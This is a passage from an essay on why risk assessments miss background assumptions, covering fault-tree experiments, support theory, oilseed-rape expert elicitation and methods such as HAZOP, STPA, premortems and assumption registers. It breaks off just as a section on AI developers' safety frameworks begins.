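In 1988 Edward Hirt and John Castellan argued that the categories were ambiguous. If a thief siphons the petrol out of a car, the failure belongs under mischief, but someone whose tree has no mischief branch can reasonably put it under the fuel system. A corroded cable might similarly move from the starting system to the battery. To the extent that the students reassigned failures in this way, they had not overlooked them, and 46.8 per cent was the wrong standard for judging their answers.

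A third possible explanation, *credibility*, is that people trust the list. They may assume that a diagram from researchers includes the main causes, and they would usually be right. This matters a lot for risk assessment because an official list has more authority than a psychologist's handout.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested these three explanations against one another. They varied how credible the story accompanying the tree was. To isolate the effect of availability, they separately observed people coming up with causes of the fault. Russo and Laurette Dubé-Rioux had already run a similar experiment with hospitality managers and attributed the managers' bias to availability.

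Craig Fox and Robert Clemen's 2005 work suggests a fourth explanation, that people start by dividing the probability evenly among the branches and then adjust too little. An even split gives "all other problems" 14 per cent in a tree with seven branches and 25 per cent in a tree with four. Fox and Clemen found that people stayed closer to an even split when they knew less about the subject, which would also explain why the mechanics did better than the students.

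The explanations call for different remedies. If people trust the list too much (credibility), a warning that it may be incomplete should fix most of the problem. If they cannot think of the missing causes (availability), a warning will make them look, but they will often find nothing without a colleague's help or a longer list. If the list is ambiguous, it needs clearer definitions. A prompt about completeness helped only partly, which is some evidence that credibility is not the whole explanation, and availability seems the most likely main cause. But ambiguity probably accounts for some of the shortfall in the table, so the figures may slightly overstate how much the students missed.

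### Support theory

The result for split branches turned out to be an instance of something more general. In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Each description has a certain amount of *support*, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of a hypothesis H rather than its alternative A is

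P(H, A) = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

where s is the support. Splitting a description into named parts, which they called *unpacking*, usually increases its support because it reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked.

Take the moss spray again, and suppose a committee is judging whether it will harm wildlife.

1. "The spray harms wildlife" has a support of 1 and "it does not" has a support of 9. The judged probability of harm is 1/10, or 10 per cent.
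2. Someone rewrites the first description as "the spray harms pond animals, soil animals, bees or other wildlife", and its support rises to 3. The judged probability is now 3/12, or 25 per cent.
3. The manufacturer rewrites the second description as "the spray stays on the path, or breaks down quickly, or is too dilute to matter, or is harmless for some other reason". Its support rises to 21, and the judged probability falls to 3/24, or 12.5 per cent.

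Nobody has learned anything about the spray at any point.

In one experiment, Tversky and Koehler asked students to estimate the shares of deaths in the United States due to different causes. The students put natural causes at 58 per cent, but their separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73 per cent. They put unnatural causes at 32 per cent, but their estimates for specific unnatural causes added up to 53 per cent. The true share of natural deaths was over 90 per cent, so naming the parts made the estimate for natural causes more accurate and the estimate for unnatural causes less accurate. Unpacking a category mostly raises the estimate and does not guarantee a better judgement.

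The students might have taken the named causes as hints from the researchers. To test this, Tversky and Koehler had people take the last digit of their own telephone number and estimate what percentage of couples have that many children. Nobody could mistake that digit for a hint, but the average estimates for the ten digits still added up to more than 100 per cent.

Later experiments produced results that the theory does not predict. The theory implies that one group's probability for a hypothesis and another group's probability for its opposite should add up to 100 per cent. *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, by Idson, Krantz and colleagues, reported totals both above and below 100. In 2004, Steven Sloman and colleagues reported that unpacking a category can lower an estimate if the named examples are unusual. People thought death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis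 or any other disease" less likely than death from "disease". A committee that illustrates "harm to wildlife" with three little-known beetle species could therefore make harm seem less likely than if it gave no examples.

Naming a pathway in a question list corrects a real tendency to overlook it, but can also make it seem more probable than the evidence warrants. The experiments therefore support adding questions more strongly than they support trusting the first estimates people give after seeing the longer list.

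### Asking people what they do not know

Fault-tree experiments test whether people notice a gap by themselves. *Known Unknowns* (Walters, Fernbach and colleagues, 2015) tested the effect of asking them to look for one. It measured *overconfidence*, the difference between how sure people are of their answers and how often they are right. Someone who is 70 per cent sure on average but gets 60 per cent of the questions right is overconfident by 10 points.

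In the first study, 134 students answered two-option general knowledge questions and listed their reasons for feeling more or less sure. Students whose reasons mentioned missing information were less overconfident. This is only a correlation, and people who feel unsure for some other reason may look for gaps to explain their doubt.

The second study had 254 participants in three groups. One group only answered questions with four options. Another listed two things they did not know that would help them answer. The third wrote two reasons why one of the options they had rejected might be right, an older technique called *consider the alternative*.

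| | Average confidence | Correct answers | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No prompt** | 61.1% | 37.6% | 23.5 points |
| **List unknowns** | 56.8% | 41.3% | 15.5 points |
| **Consider the alternative** | 61.4% | 44.2% | 17.2 points |

Listing unknowns reduced overconfidence by 8 points. Lower confidence accounted for 4.3 points and higher scores for the other 3.7, but the difference in scores was small enough to be due to chance. The prompt itself may therefore have reduced overconfidence by only about 4 points.

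The third study, with 250 people, avoided this problem. Participants answered ten questions normally and then ten with one of the two prompts. Those who listed unknowns became 5 points less confident and their scores hardly changed, so their overconfidence fell from 5.5 points to 0.8. With the other prompt, overconfidence fell from 4.5 points to 3.4. Listing unknowns lowered confidence more, and Walters and colleagues describe it as the more effective technique, but the two techniques did not differ statistically significantly in overconfidence in either study.

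Their most useful claim is that the prompt mainly affects topics on which people are normally overconfident. On those topics, such as the calories in food, it reduced overconfidence from 15.3 points to 6.8, while on others it changed little. If this holds up, a regulator could use the prompt without making committees that are already well calibrated underconfident. The evidence is only suggestive, though, because the difference between the two kinds of topic fell just short of statistical significance.

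Listing unknowns made people less confident but didn't improve their answers. In a risk assessment, that is roughly like admitting that a question may be missing without finding it. Walters and colleagues explain this by distinguishing *retrievable unknowns*, which people recognise as missing when prompted, from *unretrievable* ones, which they would first have to learn about. For example, an analyst can realise, when asked, that she doesn't know whether a country has enriched uranium, but only if she already knows that a nuclear bomb needs it.

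By this distinction, the behaviour of caesium in peat was probably retrievable for the soil scientists who had published on it, but not for the officials who reassured the Lake District farmers. A prompt would have helped only if somebody had put it to those scientists.

### Seven experts on herbicide-tolerant rape

Krayer von Krauss, Casman and Small (2004) came closer to a real assessment in *Elicitation of Expert Judgments of Uncertainty in the Risk Assessment*. They interviewed seven specialists on canola, the North American name for edible oilseed rape, about a variety that tolerates the herbicide glufosinate, as the disputed European crop did. Krayer von Krauss's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty in policy relevant sciences* (2006), describes the interviews more fully. Four of the experts were researchers at Canada's agriculture ministry, one worked at a Danish national laboratory, one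 was a public affairs director at Bayer, which makes the crop, and one withheld their affiliation.

The experts reviewed an American assessment from the 1990s, which had concluded that the crop would not harm farming. The interviewers had turned its reasoning into a diagram of causes and effects, and asked whether anything was missing. Most of the experts thought the diagram contained everything important, but one pointed out that seed sold as tolerant to one herbicide was often contaminated with genes for tolerance to another. Later interviewees agreed, when the interviewers raised this, that it was happening more and more often. Much as in the fault-tree study, people who knew about a problem did not bring it up until somebody named it.

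The experts were most uncertain about whether the crop would cross with wild relatives, how long seeds would survive in the soil, and how well the resulting plants would grow and reproduce. But the conclusion depended most on whether farmers could kill herbicide-tolerant plants by other means, and the experts thought the evidence on that was good. This may be why they rated the overall conclusion as less uncertain than many of its parts. That rating may be reasonable, because the number of hybrids matters less if another herbicide kills them.

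The experts disagreed about the quality of the evidence. Their scores for the evidence on hybrid fitness ranged from a quarter of the maximum to the maximum. One expert explained that hybrids were hard to study because so few occur. Later in 2003, other researchers estimated in Science that the crop and one of its weedy relatives could produce up to 49,000 hybrids a year in Britain. Both statements could be true, since 49,000 plants spread across the country would mean few per field, but the national total makes hybrids seem less rare.

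In another part of the interview, the interviewers asked directly about surprises. The answers raised two more issues that the official assessment had left out, the possible loss of export markets and a problem with glyphosate, the herbicide that many farmers spray to clear a field before sowing. Glyphosate kills glufosinate-tolerant plants, but glyphosate-tolerant plants survive it, so farmers have to add a second chemical, which makes it harder to farm without ploughing. Regulators assessed each crop separately, and an assessment of the glufosinate-tolerant variety alone could not have revealed this problem.

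None of the seven seemed worried about outcomes that nobody had yet thought of. Krayer von Krauss suggests that they may have been afraid of looking ignorant, or reluctant to speculate outside their own fields. They might also have sensibly judged that they had nothing useful to report about a harm nobody had identified. The chair took that position at the London meeting.

The experts' numerical ratings are less reliable than the list of issues they raised. Five of the experts also divided 100 poker chips among research topics according to how much they would pay to remove each uncertainty. Their allocations did not closely match their earlier ratings, possibly because they had misunderstood the scales or preferred to fund their own field. Hindsight may also have helped the experts identify surprises. They answered most questions as if it were still 1996 to 1998, but discussed surprises from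 the standpoint of 2003, after farmers had been growing the crop for years. The group included no farmers or campaigners, who might have named other omissions.

### From a short task to a committee

A committee has more time than a student with a fault tree, and it has several members who might notice a gap. If each of seven members independently has a 20 per cent chance of noticing a particular gap, the chance that at least one of them will notice it is 79 per cent. If all seven trained in the same field and tend to miss the same things, that chance could be as low as 20 per cent, which by Longino's argument is the more worrying possibility.

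A committee can miss something that one of its members knows if that member doesn't mention it. In a 1985 experiment by Garold Stasser and William Titus, groups of students chose between candidates for a student office. When each member held different pieces of the information that favoured the best candidate, most groups failed to choose that candidate, because they mainly discussed what everybody already knew.

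The effect of the list itself probably carries over to real risk assessments. European officials who review a company's assessment of its own GM crop start from the company's list of possible harms, which the company has an interest in keeping short. The mechanics' results suggest that experience would protect officials only partly. Officials may have even less protection with a new technology, because nobody has worked with it for fifteen years, as the mechanics had with cars.

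The size of the effect in the car experiment does not carry over to risk assessments. Fischhoff and colleagues could calculate the right answer because they knew which branches they had removed and how often people blamed them when they were visible. No one can do that for a harm that is still unknown. The missing causes in the experiment were also large and familiar, while a committee that has already listed the familiar harms is looking for rarer ones, which may be harder to notice or too unlikely to matter.

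Participants in the car experiment also never had to deal with a car that failed for a reason missing from the diagram. Committees sometimes do get such feedback, and it ought to help them, although it did little to help the scientists who kept mispredicting the contamination of the Lake District lambs.

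## Methods for finding background assumptions, and how well they have been tested

In the fault-tree and canola studies, people often knew about a missing item but did not bring it up until somebody named it. Engineers, intelligence analysts and environmental agencies have developed routines for naming such items earlier. Most of these routines are sensible, but few have been tested well. Researchers have usually counted how many items people list or asked how confident they feel, and neither measure shows whether people found an important assumption that was false.

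### Listing and scoring assumptions

The Dutch government's fifth Environmental Outlook (2000) predicted how climate change would alter the length of the growing season. Its analysts worked in seven steps, from population growth through emissions and temperature to soil moisture, and passed figures from one computer model to the next. They needed assumptions at every step, partly because the output of one model often did not fit the next.

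Kloprogge, van der Sluijs and Petersen designed a procedure for examining such calculations and described it in *A method for the analysis of assumptions in assessments* (2005). *Goals and use*, guidance from PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, sets out the procedure's seven steps.

1. Reconstruct the calculation from documents and interviews, and list its assumptions, including unstated ones.
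2. Rank the assumptions by their influence on the result.
3. Score the most important ones for how much they depended on the analyst's own judgement.
4. Pick out the weak links, which are assumptions that score badly and have a large influence.
5. Work out why they are weak and where the participants disagree.
6. Replace the weak assumptions, or repeat the calculation with alternatives.
7. Tell readers which assumptions matter and how far the result depends on them.

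In step 3, participants give each assumption up to 4 points on each of six criteria, and a low score is a warning that the assumption may be a problem. The criteria are how plausible the assumption is, how many alternatives there were, whether colleagues would have assumed the same, whether stakeholders would have, whether the analyst would have chosen differently with more time or data, and whether the analyst's own views or interests affected the choice.

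Kloprogge and colleagues tried this on two of the Outlook's hundreds of indicators after it was published. For the growing-season indicator, they listed 19 assumptions from documents and interviews. In a four-hour workshop, eight participants revised the list to 23, including eight assumptions they had contributed. One of those eight, about the carbon cycle and its links with land use, was among the four weak links. Another weak link was the assumption that the growing season was worth reporting at all, so the method can identify weak assumptions in the choice of questions as well as in the calculations.

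The second indicator, deaths and hospital admissions due to ozone, had 24 assumptions. Participants ranked the assumptions on both lists, narrowing the total from 47 to 11 key ones. Most of the other methods lack a ranking step like this.

The trial was small, though. Three people cancelled, which left five in the ozone group, and neither group had time to score everything. Kloprogge and colleagues acknowledge that the results can depend on who attends. They also did not test whether the weak links were false, or whether replacing them would have improved the analyst's predictions. *Towards a Synthesis*, on the older scoring system behind the method, recommends using such scores to direct research to the most doubtful assumptions, which seems a fair use of them.

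A more serious problem is that an assumption scores well if most colleagues would have made it. British officials' false belief that soil would trap the Chernobyl caesium would probably have scored well on three of the six criteria: plausibility, agreement among peers and, for anyone who had not heard of the research on peat, a lack of alternatives. PBL recommends involving other analysts and stakeholders because each analyst has blind spots, but this helps only if the newcomers have different blind spots.

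### Searching a system for hazards

Chemical engineers developed the *hazard and operability study*, or HAZOP, in the early 1960s. A team goes through a description of how a plant should work, part by part, and applies guide words such as "more", "less", "early" and "late". For each meaningful departure from the design, the team asks what could cause it and what would follow.

Suppose the instructions for the moss spray say to apply 10 millilitres per square metre in the morning of a dry day. With the word "more", the team might think of a gardener who uses too much. With "late", it might think of one who sprays in the evening just before it rains. It would then consider whether the rain could wash the spray into the pond where the tadpoles live, unless it had drawn the boundary of its study at the garden fence.

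*Systems-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) is a newer method, which Nancy Leveson, an American safety engineer, has developed since 2004. Analysts start with the losses they want to prevent. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back to each controller, and look for four kinds of unsafe control action.

- Somebody does not give a necessary command.
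- Somebody gives a command that is unsafe.
- The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The command stops too soon or lasts too long.

Finally, the analysts work out how each unsafe action could happen. The Three Mile Island operators' decision to cut back the emergency cooling was an example of the fourth kind. An analyst who had asked beforehand why a competent operator might do that would have had a reasonable chance of noticing the misleading gauge.

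HAZOP and STPA differ most in how they treat a system that works as intended. *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System* (Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues, 2023) points out that HAZOP users look for deviations and assume that the intended design is safe. In the British trials of herbicide-tolerant beet, the late spraying that reduced the supply of weed seeds was part of the intended use, so a HAZOP team would have had no deviation to investigate. An STPA team could have listed the spraying as an unsafe action, but only if its list of losses already included farmland wildlife.

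*STPA Primer* (Leveson, 2013) describes the aim of STPA as finding scenarios that lead to "identified hazards". The method helps people find new pathways to harms they have already named, which limits its use for finding questions that an assessment has missed.

Trials of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) have had mixed results. The only controlled experiment among them, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (2015), had 21 students analyse train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. The students used STPA, fault trees, and *failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA), in which analysts list how each component could fail. With STPA they identified more distinct safety requirements for the software but took longer. They rated the three methods about equally easy to use. The experiment counted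 the requirements but did not measure how important each one was.

Heikkilä and colleagues instead had two teams of researchers analyse the same system, driverless vehicles that carry containers around a port. Three people used STPA and two used HAZOP for about the same length of time, and the teams came up with mostly similar scenarios. They had agreed on a description of the system beforehand and exchanged some ideas, which may have made their results more alike. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) also reports similar results from the two methods, for a system that brakes a car before a collision.

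Other reports are more favourable to STPA. Kim's lecture slides describe a trial at the Japanese space agency in which engineers using STPA found everything in the fault tree for an unmanned spacecraft, plus further scenarios. Teikari's review for the nuclear field mentions faults that analysts found with STPA after older methods had missed them. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* rates STPA above an established method from aviation. However, a second analysis of almost any system will reveal something new, so a fair comparison also needs a team that repeats the old method.

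The STPA Handbook claims much more than this evidence supports. According to Heikkilä and colleagues, it says that in every comparison STPA users have found all the scenarios that other methods produced and many more, but it gives no direct references. It also presents the four kinds of unsafe action as a complete list. The list may be complete for control actions, but claiming so is slightly at odds with the method's purpose of finding what other lists leave out.

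### Imagining failure and arguing the other side

Group methods need less training. US intelligence analysts use a *key assumptions check*, in which they write down their conclusion, list everything that must be true for it to hold, and ask why they believe each item and what would change their minds. The CIA's manual illustrates this with the 2002 sniper attacks in the Washington area. The police were looking for a white van and many people expected a lone white gunman, but the killers were two black men in a blue car.

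The example is persuasive because we now know which assumptions were wrong. Welton Chang and colleagues complained in 2018 that intelligence agencies had adopted such techniques with very little testing. There still seems to be no good trial of how often a key assumptions check finds a false assumption.

There is more evidence on the *premortem*, which the psychologist Gary Klein popularised in 2007. The leader of a project tells the team to imagine that the plan has already failed badly. Each person writes down reasons for the failure alone, then they take turns reading out one reason at a time until all are recorded, and the leader revises the plan. In one military software project, somebody who had said nothing until then revealed that the program would run too slowly on the laptops used in the field. The premortem seems best suited to cases like this, where someone already knows about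 a problem but has not found a polite way to raise it.

Collins, in *The premortem*, calls the research on the premortem technique thin. That research begins with a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington, in which people gave about 30 per cent more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had certainly happened. Klein cited this as a 30 per cent improvement in *correctly* identifying reasons, but Collins points out that the researchers did not assess whether the reasons were good.

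In *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence* (Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, 2010), 178 students evaluated a plan for a lockdown during a flu epidemic, using one of five approaches. Collins reports that the premortem lowered their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons did. *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) found a similar drop among 53 students who assessed a plan for dealing with a security breach at their university. In a second experiment with 43 students, those who did the premortem in groups lost no more confidence than those who did it alone, although a sample that small could easily miss a moderate difference.

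Lowering people's confidence is an improvement only if they were overconfident, and it can leave their plans unchanged. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports four experiments in which 2,345 people predicted basketball and American football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. The premortem reduced their confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But they blamed their imagined failures more on luck, the weather and other things outside their control, and they were no more likely to try to improve their results. An official who imagined the failure of a pesticide approval might similarly blame careless farmers instead of the committee's assumptions.

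In the most relevant trial, published in 2016, Gallop, Willy and Bischoff gave 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, in teams of four to six, a plan to fit a torpedo with a new kind of fuse. Each team had 45 minutes to find the plan's risks, using either a premortem or ordinary brainstorming. A panel of experts who did not know which method a team had used scored the risks for creativity and plausibility. The plan came from a real project that had run into trouble nobody foresaw, so the panel could also check whether a team had thought of what actually went wrong.

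The premortem teams listed more risks that were both creative and plausible, and were more likely to identify the real surprises. This is good evidence because the participants were professionals and their answers could be compared with something like a correct one. However, the 101 participants formed only about 20 teams, or ten per method. *How to Catch a Black Swan*, Gallop's thesis on the experiment, reports that the premortem was superior in three of the hypothesis tests, which is a weaker claim than that it was superior in all of them.

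Miller, who led an outside team reviewing concepts and strategies for the US Defense Department from 2002 to 2007, writes that in about two dozen reviews the team always learned something new from a premortem. He also warns that people within government may misuse the results. That seems likely, since a written list of the ways a plan could fail is also useful to anyone who wants to stop it.

A *devil's advocate* argues against a proposal regardless of their own view. In a 1990 meta-analysis of experiments, Charles Schwenk found that people made better decisions when they received such a critique along with an expert's advice than when they received the advice alone. He found no clear advantage over expert advice for *dialectical inquiry*, in which someone builds a rival plan on opposite assumptions, although it sounds like a better way to expose assumptions.

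In 1986, David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan rated the assumptions that groups of business students identified. Groups using dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy did better than those using ordinary discussion, and dialectical inquiry did best. But students in the ordinary discussion groups were happier with their groups and more willing to accept the decision, which helps explain why committees don't use these techniques more often.

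Role-playing also seems to be a poor substitute for a real opponent. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues reported in 2001 that people thought of more original ideas after hearing someone who truly disagreed than after hearing a devil's advocate. Denmark and Austria were real opponents in the oilseed rape case, and a British official assigned to argue their side would probably have given up sooner.

### Bringing in other comparators

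Andy Stirling and Sue Mayer tried a method called *multicriteria mapping*, which gives opponents a formal place in the assessment. In the late 1990s they interviewed twelve people from different sides of the British debate about GM crops, including industry, government and campaign groups. In the procedure, each person does the following:

1. Compare several options, here GM oilseed rape under various controls, conventional farming and organic farming, and add others if they like.
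2. Choose the criteria for judging them.
3. Score each option on each criterion twice, once optimistically and once pessimistically.
4. Give each criterion a weight, which makes it possible to rank the options.

Suppose one person scores a GM crop at 80 for yield and between 20 and 60 for wildlife, and an organic crop at 50 for yield and 70 for wildlife. If wildlife gets less than 37.5 per cent of the weight, the GM crop ranks higher even with a wildlife score of 20. If wildlife gets more than 75 per cent, the organic crop ranks higher even if the GM crop scores 60. Between these weights, the ranking depends on how the GM crop actually affects wildlife, so research could settle it. This method separates disputes about facts from disputes about values, which official committees often mix up.

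Stirling and Mayer found that the participants cared about many things the official assessment did not cover, such as economic effects and who would benefit. They did not combine the twelve rankings into one, because the differences were part of the result.

Twelve people are too few to represent anyone, and the researchers chose them. Both researchers also had views on the subject. Mayer ran GeneWatch, a group critical of genetic engineering, and the STEPS Centre, which Stirling later co-directed, argues that regulators should consider more alternatives to GM crops. That doesn't invalidate the method, since supporters of the crops also set their own scores and weights. But people can find missing criteria and comparators this way much more easily than false beliefs about nature. If all twelve had believed that hybrids were sterile, their scores would all have reflected that belief.

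### Recording what could defeat an argument

In aviation, railways and nuclear power, a company often has to write a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The company divides the main claim into smaller ones until each rests on a test, a calculation or a record. In 2015 John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein proposed that safety cases also record *defeaters*, reasons the argument could be wrong. There are three kinds, illustrated here with the claim that the tolerance gene won't persist in weeds because hybrids are mostly sterile.

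- A *rebutting* defeater is a reason the claim could be false. Somebody might find a population of weeds that has kept the gene for years.
- An *undermining* defeater casts doubt on the evidence. Perhaps the researchers surveyed too few weeds to detect a rare hybrid.
- An *undercutting* defeater accepts the evidence but breaks its connection to the claim. First-generation hybrids could be nearly sterile while their descendants recover.

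The third kind of defeater is the most useful for finding hidden assumptions, because it directs attention to the step from evidence to conclusion, where Longino says assumptions enter. The writers then try to answer each defeater and openly list those they cannot answer. If they have answered four out of five, they record this as 4|5 and do not treat it as an 80 per cent chance that the claim is true. This is wise, because the fifth could be enough to defeat the claim, and so could a sixth that nobody listed. The possibility of an unlisted defeater is the same weakness that Kyle Stanford finds in eliminative inference.

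The evidence for defeaters consists mostly of worked examples, but one well-documented accident shows what goes wrong when people don't seriously question a safety case. On 2 September 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. The Royal Air Force had a recent safety case for the Nimrod, but Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that its writers had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and about 30 per cent unclassified. He concluded that the safety case had become a paperwork exercise because people widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway after 30 years of flying.

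An extra column for defeaters would not have helped people who thought they already knew the answer. It might have helped if someone outside the project had written the entries and the project team had needed that person's agreement to close them.

### Deciding in advance when to reopen a question

All the methods above depend on somebody thinking of the problem before approval. With monitoring, officials can also learn from what happens afterwards, but they have to recognise signs of a problem. Each failed prediction about the Lake District caesium was such a sign. In June 1986 the government restricted sheep movements there for three weeks, but the last British restrictions did not end until 2012.

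A *reopening trigger* is a result that assessors agree in advance will require them to reconsider their questions. In the Lake District case, they could have written down in June 1986 that an independent soil scientist would review the prediction if lambs were still over the limit in September. A workable trigger specifies what to measure and when, how large a change counts, who has to act and what they have to do.

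The American rotavirus vaccine of 1998 shows how quickly a new risk can be recognized when people know what to look for. In trials before approval, 5 of about 10,000 vaccinated infants developed a dangerous bowel blockage, compared with 1 of about 4,600 unvaccinated infants. The difference could easily have been due to chance, but regulators listed the condition as a possible side effect and watched for it. By July 1999 doctors had reported 15 cases, and the government suspended its recommendation of the vaccine. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine that October, little more than a year after approval.

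The harm in this case was sudden, and doctors would notice it without a special survey. For a GM crop, the chance of seeing a trigger depends on how thoroughly people look for it. If 1 weed in 1,000 is herbicide-tolerant, a botanist who tests 200 weeds has only an 18 per cent chance of finding one, and would need to test about 3,000 to have a 95 per cent chance. A report that no tolerant weeds were found is therefore of little use unless it gives the number tested.

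Reopening the question also achieves little if nobody can act on the answer. Van Zwanenberg recounts that the environment ministers who demanded monitoring before the 2001 directive also wanted GM food to be traceable, so that officials could withdraw it if an unknown hazard was discovered. He sees both demands as an attempt to respond to ignorance. But officials can recall seed more easily than pollen, so a trigger for reopening the question gives less protection against a plant that can spread by itself.

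Triggers can also fail because people renegotiate them. The limit for bee colony losses rose from 7 to 10 per cent after manufacturers objected. The new limit may be more reasonable, but a limit is easier to trust if it was set before anyone knew which products would exceed it.

### An assumption register for the 1994 oilseed rape

An *assumption register* lists background assumptions and gives the support for each one, the effect if it is false, and a way to test it. The register below takes the four assumptions behind the case for the herbicide-tolerant oilseed rape and adds a fifth, about wildlife. The scores run from 1 to 5, where 5 means the weakest support or the worst effect. They are illustrative, since nobody gave these scores in 1994 and another person could reasonably choose different ones.

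| Assumption | Support in 1994 | Weakness of support | Effect if false | Product | Possible test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The new spraying leaves as much food for wildlife as the old** | no direct comparison | 5 | 4 | 20 | split fields between the two systems and count weeds and insects |
| **Hybrids and their descendants are rare and mostly sterile** | plant breeders' experience, mostly from crosses with the crop | 4 | 3 | 12 | cross hybrids with the weed for several generations |
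| **Volunteer and feral rape are separate populations** | little beyond separate studies of each | 5 | 2 | 10 | follow pollen and seed between fields and verges |
| **Farmers can kill tolerant plants by other means** | long experience with other herbicides | 2 | 5 | 10 | survey farmers, including organic ones; grow crops with different tolerances side by side |
| **The tolerance gene is costly to a weed** | analogy with familiar plants | 4 | 2 | 8 | compare weeds with and without the gene |

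The product gives only a rough order for the tests. If farmers' ability to use other herbicides got a 3 for weakness instead of a 2, its product would rise from 10 to 15 and it would move from joint third place to second. The assumption about separate populations also has a product of 10, but its support is poor and its effect is small. A committee should look at both scores before it treats two such assumptions alike.

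The rows also depend on each other. Fertile hybrids are much less worrying if farmers can easily kill the tolerant weeds, so the effect scores for the gene's spread are low only because the assumption about other herbicides looks sound. If that assumption failed, the scores for hybrids, feral plants and the cost of the gene would have to rise. It had already failed for an organic farmer in Austria, who would give it 5 for weakness and 5 for effect, and the product of 25 would put it at the top. The register can't show whose scores are right, but in 1994 it would have shown that London and Vienna disagreed more about that row than about the biology of hybrids.

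The effort a test requires also matters. Testing the effect on wildlife eventually took trials in 266 fields, while researchers could cross hybrids with weeds in a greenhouse for a few generations. It would have made sense to start the greenhouse test at once, even though its row comes second.

The register also benefits heavily from hindsight. Baruch Fischhoff, who later ran the fault-tree study, showed in 1975 that people who know how an event turned out judge that outcome to have been more likely, and do not realise that the knowledge has influenced them. Using only what people had written by 1994 partly corrects for this. Jørgensen's paper on spontaneous hybrids meets that condition. So does the concern about wildlife, since Dick Potts had argued by 1986 that herbicides were starving partridge chicks by removing the weeds their insect food lived on.

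But the right paper is easy to find once you know what you are looking for. A committee in 1994 might have listed 50 assumptions, and the row about wildlife might have been number 38 or missing. The example suggests that a register could have helped officials decide which of their known doubts to test first, but it provides little evidence about whether they would have thought of the top row.

### What the methods cost

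| Method | What people can find with it | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumption analysis** | unstated assumptions in a calculation | two case studies; in one, participants supplied 8 of 23 assumptions | widely shared assumptions score well |
| **HAZOP** | departures from the intended design | case studies, with results much like STPA's | treats the intended design as safe |
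| **STPA** | new pathways to a known loss | an experiment with 21 students, plus case studies | somebody has to name the loss first |
| **Key assumptions check** | premises behind a conclusion | worked examples | almost untested |
| **Premortem** | doubts that people have not voiced | a trial with 101 professionals | people may lose confidence but change nothing |
| **Devil's advocacy** | flaws in a particular proposal | a meta-analysis of experiments | weaker than real disagreement |
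| **Multicriteria mapping** | missing criteria and comparators | one study with twelve people | leaves shared factual errors in place |
| **Recorded defeaters** | gaps between evidence and claim | worked examples | project teams may dismiss doubts about their own work |
| **Reopening triggers** | harms that appear in the chosen measurements | histories of individual products | slow or unmeasured harms set off nothing |

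Adding an item to any of these lists takes almost no effort, but investigating it can take a lot. Heikkilä and colleagues note that neither HAZOP nor STPA includes guidance on which hazards to deal with first. A committee with 200 unranked items will tend to work on the easiest ones, and a company can hide an awkward item among the rest.

Ranking adds its own problems, because scores look more rigorous than they are. In FMEA, analysts multiply scores for severity, probability and detectability to decide what to fix first. Usually a fault scores higher on detectability if it is *harder* to detect. But Sulaman and colleagues describe their scale as giving a higher score to faults that existing controls are likely to catch, which would rank an obvious fault above a hidden one of the same severity and probability. This may just be a slip in the description, but it shows how easily analysts can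 produce precise-looking scores that put faults in the wrong order.

Delay does harm when it prolongs a harmful practice. In Britain, GM maize was better for weeds and their seeds than conventional maize sprayed with atrazine, so each extra year spent questioning the GM crop would have meant another year of the worse system. The best protection against pointless delay is probably to ask, before starting a test, whether any plausible result would change the decision. If a committee would approve the crop whatever the answer, the question belongs in a research programme or the monitoring plan.

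If a method becomes compulsory, people also learn to apply it with as little effort as possible. European law now requires companies to explain their assumptions, and the easiest way to comply is to list the ones everybody already accepts. Someone who did not write the list could check a few entries each year and publish the results, which would at least make careless entries embarrassing.

### Assumptions that everyone in the room shares

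The evidence that these methods work is weakest for assumptions that everyone present shares, which are the ones that matter most in this subject. A premortem gets people to voice their private doubts, but they can't doubt a belief they haven't noticed. Peer scoring makes a common belief look strong, and a devil's advocate with the same training as the rest of the committee usually attacks the parts of a proposal that are already controversial.

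Hardly anyone has tested whether these methods find background assumptions, partly because it is difficult. Researchers need to know that an assumption is false before they can count how many people find it, and if the experts who design the experiment share the assumption, they will leave it off the list of things to be found. Gallop's torpedo experiment avoided this problem by using an old project whose surprises were already known. But the brainstorming teams and the premortem teams were both made up of managers and engineers, so the experiment could not show whether outsiders would have found more.

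Researchers could extend that design to risk assessment fairly cheaply. They would collect perhaps 20 old approvals, half of which later turned out badly, and give the original documents to groups of people who did not know the outcomes. Some groups would use one of these methods, and others would discuss the case for the same length of time without one. Some groups of each kind would include a farmer, a soil scientist or another outsider. The researchers would count how many of the assumptions each group identified later proved false, and how many of its plausible alarms came to nothing. The ten good approvals are essential because a group that objected to everything would find every false assumption in the other ten.

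## How the questions asked of AI systems have changed

The companies that build the most capable AI systems largely decide for themselves which dangers to test for. Each writes a *safety framework*, a policy that lists the dangerous abilities it will look for in a new model (a trained AI system) and the precautions it will take if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. All three have since revised their lists, so readers can compare versions, as with the European directives on GM crops, although the frameworks are company policies and not laws.

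### What the developers added and dropped

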